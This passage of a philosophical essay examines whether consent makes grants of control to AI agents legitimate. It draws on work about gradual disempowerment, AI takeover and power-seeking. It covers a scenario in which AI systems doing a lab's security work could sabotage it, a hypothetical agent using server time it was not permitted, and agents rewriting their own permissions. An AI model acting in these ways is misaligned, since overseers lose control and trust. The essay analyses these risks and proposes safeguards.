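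The case for treating consent as sufficient is strongest when a grant affects only the person who gives it. *Towards a Design Toolkit of Informed Consent Models Across Fields* (Loosman and Nickel, 2022) describes a financial app that connects to people's bank accounts, analyses their spending and can block some of their money for fixed expenses. A woman with no dependants might let the app block the money for her rent, knowing exactly what it does and being able to manage without it. Anyone who calls that control illegitimate has to explain why she may not run her own budget as she likes. The arguments about third parties and alternatives don't apply to her, so her valid consent seems enough to make the app's control legitimate.

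Few grants affect only the person who gives them. Access to a mailbox, for example, includes access to other people's letters. Even grants like hers can add up. If five million people let the same app hold back £800 each, its operator would control £4 billion and could decide which banks held it. Lazar observes that effects which are modest for each individual can give a company a great deal of power when it controls them all.

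### Many grants, each of them valid

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing it. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions depend on human work. A state that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to offer them something in return. If AI systems do the work, the state needs its citizens less and has less reason to listen to them.

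Competition would drive the change, because firms that keep people in charge would be slower and more expensive than firms that don't. Attempts to protect people in one area could leave them weaker in another. For example, a government could pay an income to everyone who had lost their job, but citizens would then rely on the government for money, and the government would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become practically irreversible.

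Their argument about incentives also raises a hard case for consent. Suppose the owner of Dana's firm makes five grants over five years, letting the agent delete duplicates, then pay small bills, then choose suppliers, then set prices, and finally decide whom to hire. Thousands of other owners do the same, until AI systems make most of the region's decisions about trade and work, a result that no owner agreed to or was asked to approve.

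Every grant in this chain seems valid. Each owner is of sound mind, understands what he is handing over and is entitled to decide how his firm buys paper. The vendor may know that widespread use of its agents would leave people with less control. On Bromwich and Millum's account, it must say so if it has reason to believe that this information would affect an owner's decision. It wouldn't affect most owners' decisions, because one small firm's refusal changes almost nothing. Competition isn't duress either, because an owner has no legitimate complaint against a rival for cutting its costs, just as the club owner had none about Uncool's boycott.

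The last grants in the chain may be invalid. Lazar holds that consent is effective only if the person has a reasonable alternative, and an owner who will go bankrupt unless he lets the agent set his prices doesn't have one. But the early grants pass this test, even though they helped create the pressure on the later owners. Under this test, only the owners who resisted longest gave invalid consent, so it doesn't explain what went wrong.

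A better explanation is that people consent to an act as it is described to them, and nobody described the overall result to the owners and asked them to accept it. The same problem arises on a small scale when an agent has separate permissions to read customer records and to post advertisements. There, one firm can consider the combination and forbid it, but no single owner can do that for an economy.

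A defender of consent can reply that nobody needs to approve the overall result. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a million people who each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, which makes him far richer than anyone else. Nozick thought that if the original distribution was just and everyone paid freely, the new one is just too. G. A. Cohen objected that wealth on that scale gives its owner power over other people, including those who never bought a ticket. Cohen's objection is stronger for AI systems, because owners give them control over decisions that affect everyone, including children who will inherit the resulting economy without having made any of the grants.

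All this assumes that Kulveit and colleagues are right about where the grants would lead, and they support their prediction mainly with reasoning and historical analogies. They note that payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of American output for more than a century, through the arrival of electricity and computers. They think AI is different because earlier inventions took over particular tasks, while AI may come to do almost all mental work better than people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests an intermediate stage in which people who work with AI assistants outcompete people who work alone, even if the teams' work reflects human values less well. These arguments show that a series of valid grants could produce a result none of the granters would have chosen, but not that it will.

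### Grants that nobody can take back

The chain would be less worrying if owners could withdraw their grants whenever they liked, but some grants are permanent by design. The best-known limit on permanent grants is the rule against selling oneself into slavery. Mill defended that rule in *On Liberty*, although he opposed most interference with people's choices about their own lives. He thought we respect a person's choices because his liberty matters, and that this reason doesn't support letting him sell himself, since he would give up all his future liberty. Nozick disagreed and thought a free system would allow such a sale.

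Mill's reasoning would count against a grant that gave an AI system irrevocable control of a person's money, mail and medical decisions. The comparison with slavery is imperfect, because her body would still be free and no court would return her to the system if she walked away. Mill's reasoning also doesn't apply to every irreversible choice. People make gifts they can't reclaim, and Dana can validly approve the permanent deletion of duplicate photographs. She loses the photographs but keeps her say over everything else. The slavery rule concerns giving up the power to decide, and it seems to matter most when people give it up over a large part of their lives.

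Some permanent arrangements are acceptable. People put money into trusts that they can't revoke, but courts can remove the trustees, who owe duties to the beneficiaries. A permanent grant of savings to an AI system would be easier to defend if someone independent could replace the system when it did badly.

The argument is stronger for a society than for an individual. Lazar compares a community's authorisation of its rulers to consent, and says the community must be able to tell whether its authorisation is still current and reverse it if necessary. People who handed over control permanently would be deciding for everyone born later, which they have no more right to do than to sell another person into slavery.

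A grant can also become irreversible by accident. Kulveit and colleagues predict that firms and workers will stop investing in skills that machines are expected to take over. Dana could then remove the agent's role with one click and find that nobody at the firm knows how its invoices are organised. She would still have the right to withdraw permission, but the firm could hardly manage without the agent. Before making a grant that would replace people's skills, a firm could estimate how long it would take to do the work without the agent, and keep that time acceptably short.

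### Can consent identify dangerous power-seeking?

Writers on AI safety worry that AI systems will seek power, because things like money and computing power help with almost any goal. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) uses "power" to mean roughly this, the type of thing that helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective. By that definition, an agent seeks power whenever it asks Dana for a wider role or a bigger budget. Most such requests are ordinary, so the writers need to separate them from the dangerous ones.

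In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doesn't count voluntary transfers of power to AI systems as a loss of control. In a later essay, he describes rogue behaviour as gaining or keeping power in "problematic and unintended ways". Valid consent looks like a good way to make "problematic" precise. Theft, fraud and blackmail would all count as problematic because the victim did not validly agree, while asking Dana for a role and accepting her answer would not. Consent is clearly part of the distinction, but consent alone gives the wrong answer in some cases.

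An agent can gain access harmlessly without valid consent. Suppose an agent finishes a compression job by using ten minutes of idle computing time on a server that its firm had not let it use. The firm can fairly object, and it should find out why the limit failed. But those ten minutes don't reduce anyone's control over their life or over society. An agent that ignores small limits may also ignore large ones, which is a good reason to record every breach, even harmless ones.

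The opposite case, in which a valid grant creates a danger, is more serious. Carlsmith points out that AI systems could sabotage a laboratory's cybersecurity more easily if they were already doing most of the security work. The laboratory's directors might give them that work with full information, after careful debate and with every right to do so, and nobody would be deceived or wronged. But the laboratory would then depend on the systems' continued good behaviour, and if they later turned against it, the valid grant would have made their attack easier. Carlsmith calls the same situation on the scale of humanity "global vulnerability", in which people stay in charge only because AI systems choose not to take over or because efforts to restrict them succeed.

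Bales distinguishes three ways in which AI systems could disempower people, which shows more exactly where consent matters. In domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. In incapacitation, people lose the ability to build flourishing lives, and in disenfranchisement, humans lose their influence over the direction of civilisation.

Consent bears most directly on domination. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, in which an honourable basketball coach decides how the players train and what positions they play. She has power over them but doesn't disempower them, because they agree to it and she uses it for their benefit. Bales leaves open what makes power illegitimate, but he thinks it probably matters whether the holder could use it against the others' interests. So players who had agreed to a coach they could never leave might still be dominated.

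The other two forms depend on what people can still do, and agreement doesn't change that. If everyone on Earth validly agreed to let AI systems run civilisation for ever, humans would still be disenfranchised. Bales mostly sets aside whether that would be bad, and he allows that some kinds of disempowerment might be desirable. He also concludes that the most radical kinds would require extremely strong AI systems, and the case for expecting such systems is speculative.

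A firm deciding on a grant therefore has to consider separately whether it has the authority to make the grant and what the grant would let the agent do later. Carlsmith recommends controlling both what AI systems want and what they are able to do. Every grant adds to what they are able to do, so controlling their abilities matters even when the granter's consent is valid.

### Is consent always necessary?

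Medical researchers sometimes run studies without participants' full consent. Pragmatic trials compare treatments in ordinary care, and many add little risk. *Ethical issues in pragmatic randomized controlled trials* reports that most writers on the subject accept a simplified form of consent, or none, when the risk is low, because they think consent is meant to deal with the added risks of research. Others think people have a right not to be experimented on without their agreement, however safe the experiment is.

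According to *Empirical research related to the ethics of pragmatic clinical trials*, patients and ethics committees tend to accept simplified consent in low-risk studies if people can easily opt out. Merely notifying people raises more concern, particularly when the trial affects their own treatment. By analogy, the vendor might let its agent read the sizes of a few more folders after telling Dana and giving her a simple way to refuse, but it could hardly give the agent the power to delete on the same basis.

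### Fair dealing and trustworthiness

Under Miller and Wertheimer's fair transaction model, a requester may act on a person's agreement if it has treated her fairly and responded reasonably to what she appeared to agree to, even if she understood it poorly. Dana's thirtieth click of the day could therefore permit the deletion of the contracts if the vendor had worded and spaced its prompts sensibly and had no sign that she had stopped reading.

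The advantage of this model is that vendors can check their own conduct more easily than a customer's understanding. Its drawback is that Dana's firm could lose its only contracts through a decision she never really made, and have no grounds for complaint against anyone. The firm and the vendor would still have to agree on who bears such losses, and the vendor could take on that responsibility by promising to keep a copy of anything its agent deletes.

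The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites Manson and O'Neill for a different view, that consent requirements protect people against wrongs such as assault, deceit and coercion. *Patients’ perceived purpose of clinical informed consent* describes a similar view, which it calls Kantian, that a doctor needs honest permission but doesn't have to make the patient deliberate. Under such a view, the vendor would owe Dana an honest message, a record of what the agent did and a named person who would answer for it, but it wouldn't have to make sure she had weighed every risk. Her approval after the evening chat would probably stand, because the agent neither lied to her nor threatened her.

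The Encyclopedia objects that a doctor should correct a patient's misunderstanding of a serious risk even if nobody has deceived or coerced the patient. Likewise, the vendor should correct the trainee who thought a "role" was a job title. Manson and O'Neill could answer that knowingly relying on her mistake is close to deceiving her.

Trustworthiness also can't replace permission altogether. The skilled investor doesn't gain a right to her friend's money by being honest, and Lazar remarks that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator. A vendor with a perfect record would still need someone at the firm to grant its agent access.

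### Public rules, and limits that no consent can lift

Laws can protect people whom no vendor could realistically ask for consent. For example, a law could require vendors to keep deleted business records for thirty days. Dana's customers would then be safer without having to answer any prompts, and Dana would have less to check before approving the role.

People have to accept the authority of whoever makes such rules, and philosophers disagree about what could justify that authority. John Rawls argued that power needs a basis no reasonable person would reject. Stone and Mittelstadt think this works better for basic rights than for detailed questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as how many errors a program may make. They prefer democratic authorisation, which gives people equal influence over the rules even when people disagree about them.

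*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* puts more weight on acceptance, and treats a system as illegitimate if the people subject to it don't regard its rule as rightful. Stone and Mittelstadt object to relying on public belief because it can be mistaken. Enron and Volkswagen had good reputations before their misconduct came to light. Popular trust in a vendor would therefore be weak evidence that the vendor deserves its power over customers' records.

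Secret authority is a problem for all of these approaches. Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 100 special constables to enforce its litter rules, but keeps no record of the choice. When one of them orders a resident to pick up some litter, nobody can check whether he has the right to. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give him any authority. A public register of which agents may delete customers' records, and for whom, would avoid this failure.

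Public rules also have drawbacks. A rule that suits a bank may be a burden on a small shop, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a rule sacrifices, the more companies will try to get around it. A country that adopts strict limits on its own may also lose business to countries that don't. Even if a public rule allows vendors to offer deletion, this vendor would still need consent from Dana's firm to delete her files.

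Some rules would apply even if the granter wanted to waive them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and limiting AI systems' ownership of assets and participation in markets. They expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. For a cloud account, a legislature might forbid vendors from holding a role that the customer can't revoke or letting an agent change its own permissions.

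A firm's owner who understands the danger and wants to give an agent irrevocable control could call these limits paternalistic and ask why the law should stop him. His objection is strongest against a rule that protects him only from his own losses, such as a ban on deleting a firm's last backup when nobody else depends on it. It is weaker against the two limits for Dana's cloud account. The ban on irrevocable roles leaves him free to decide differently later, as the slavery rule does. The ban on agents rewriting their own permissions protects every other customer, whose consent such an agent would make unreliable.

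*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that written restrictions work only if procedures and technical controls enforce them, because a system may be able to access more than it is authorized to. The cloud company could enforce both limits in its software by making every role expire after a year and refusing any request from an agent to edit its own role, whatever Dana had approved.
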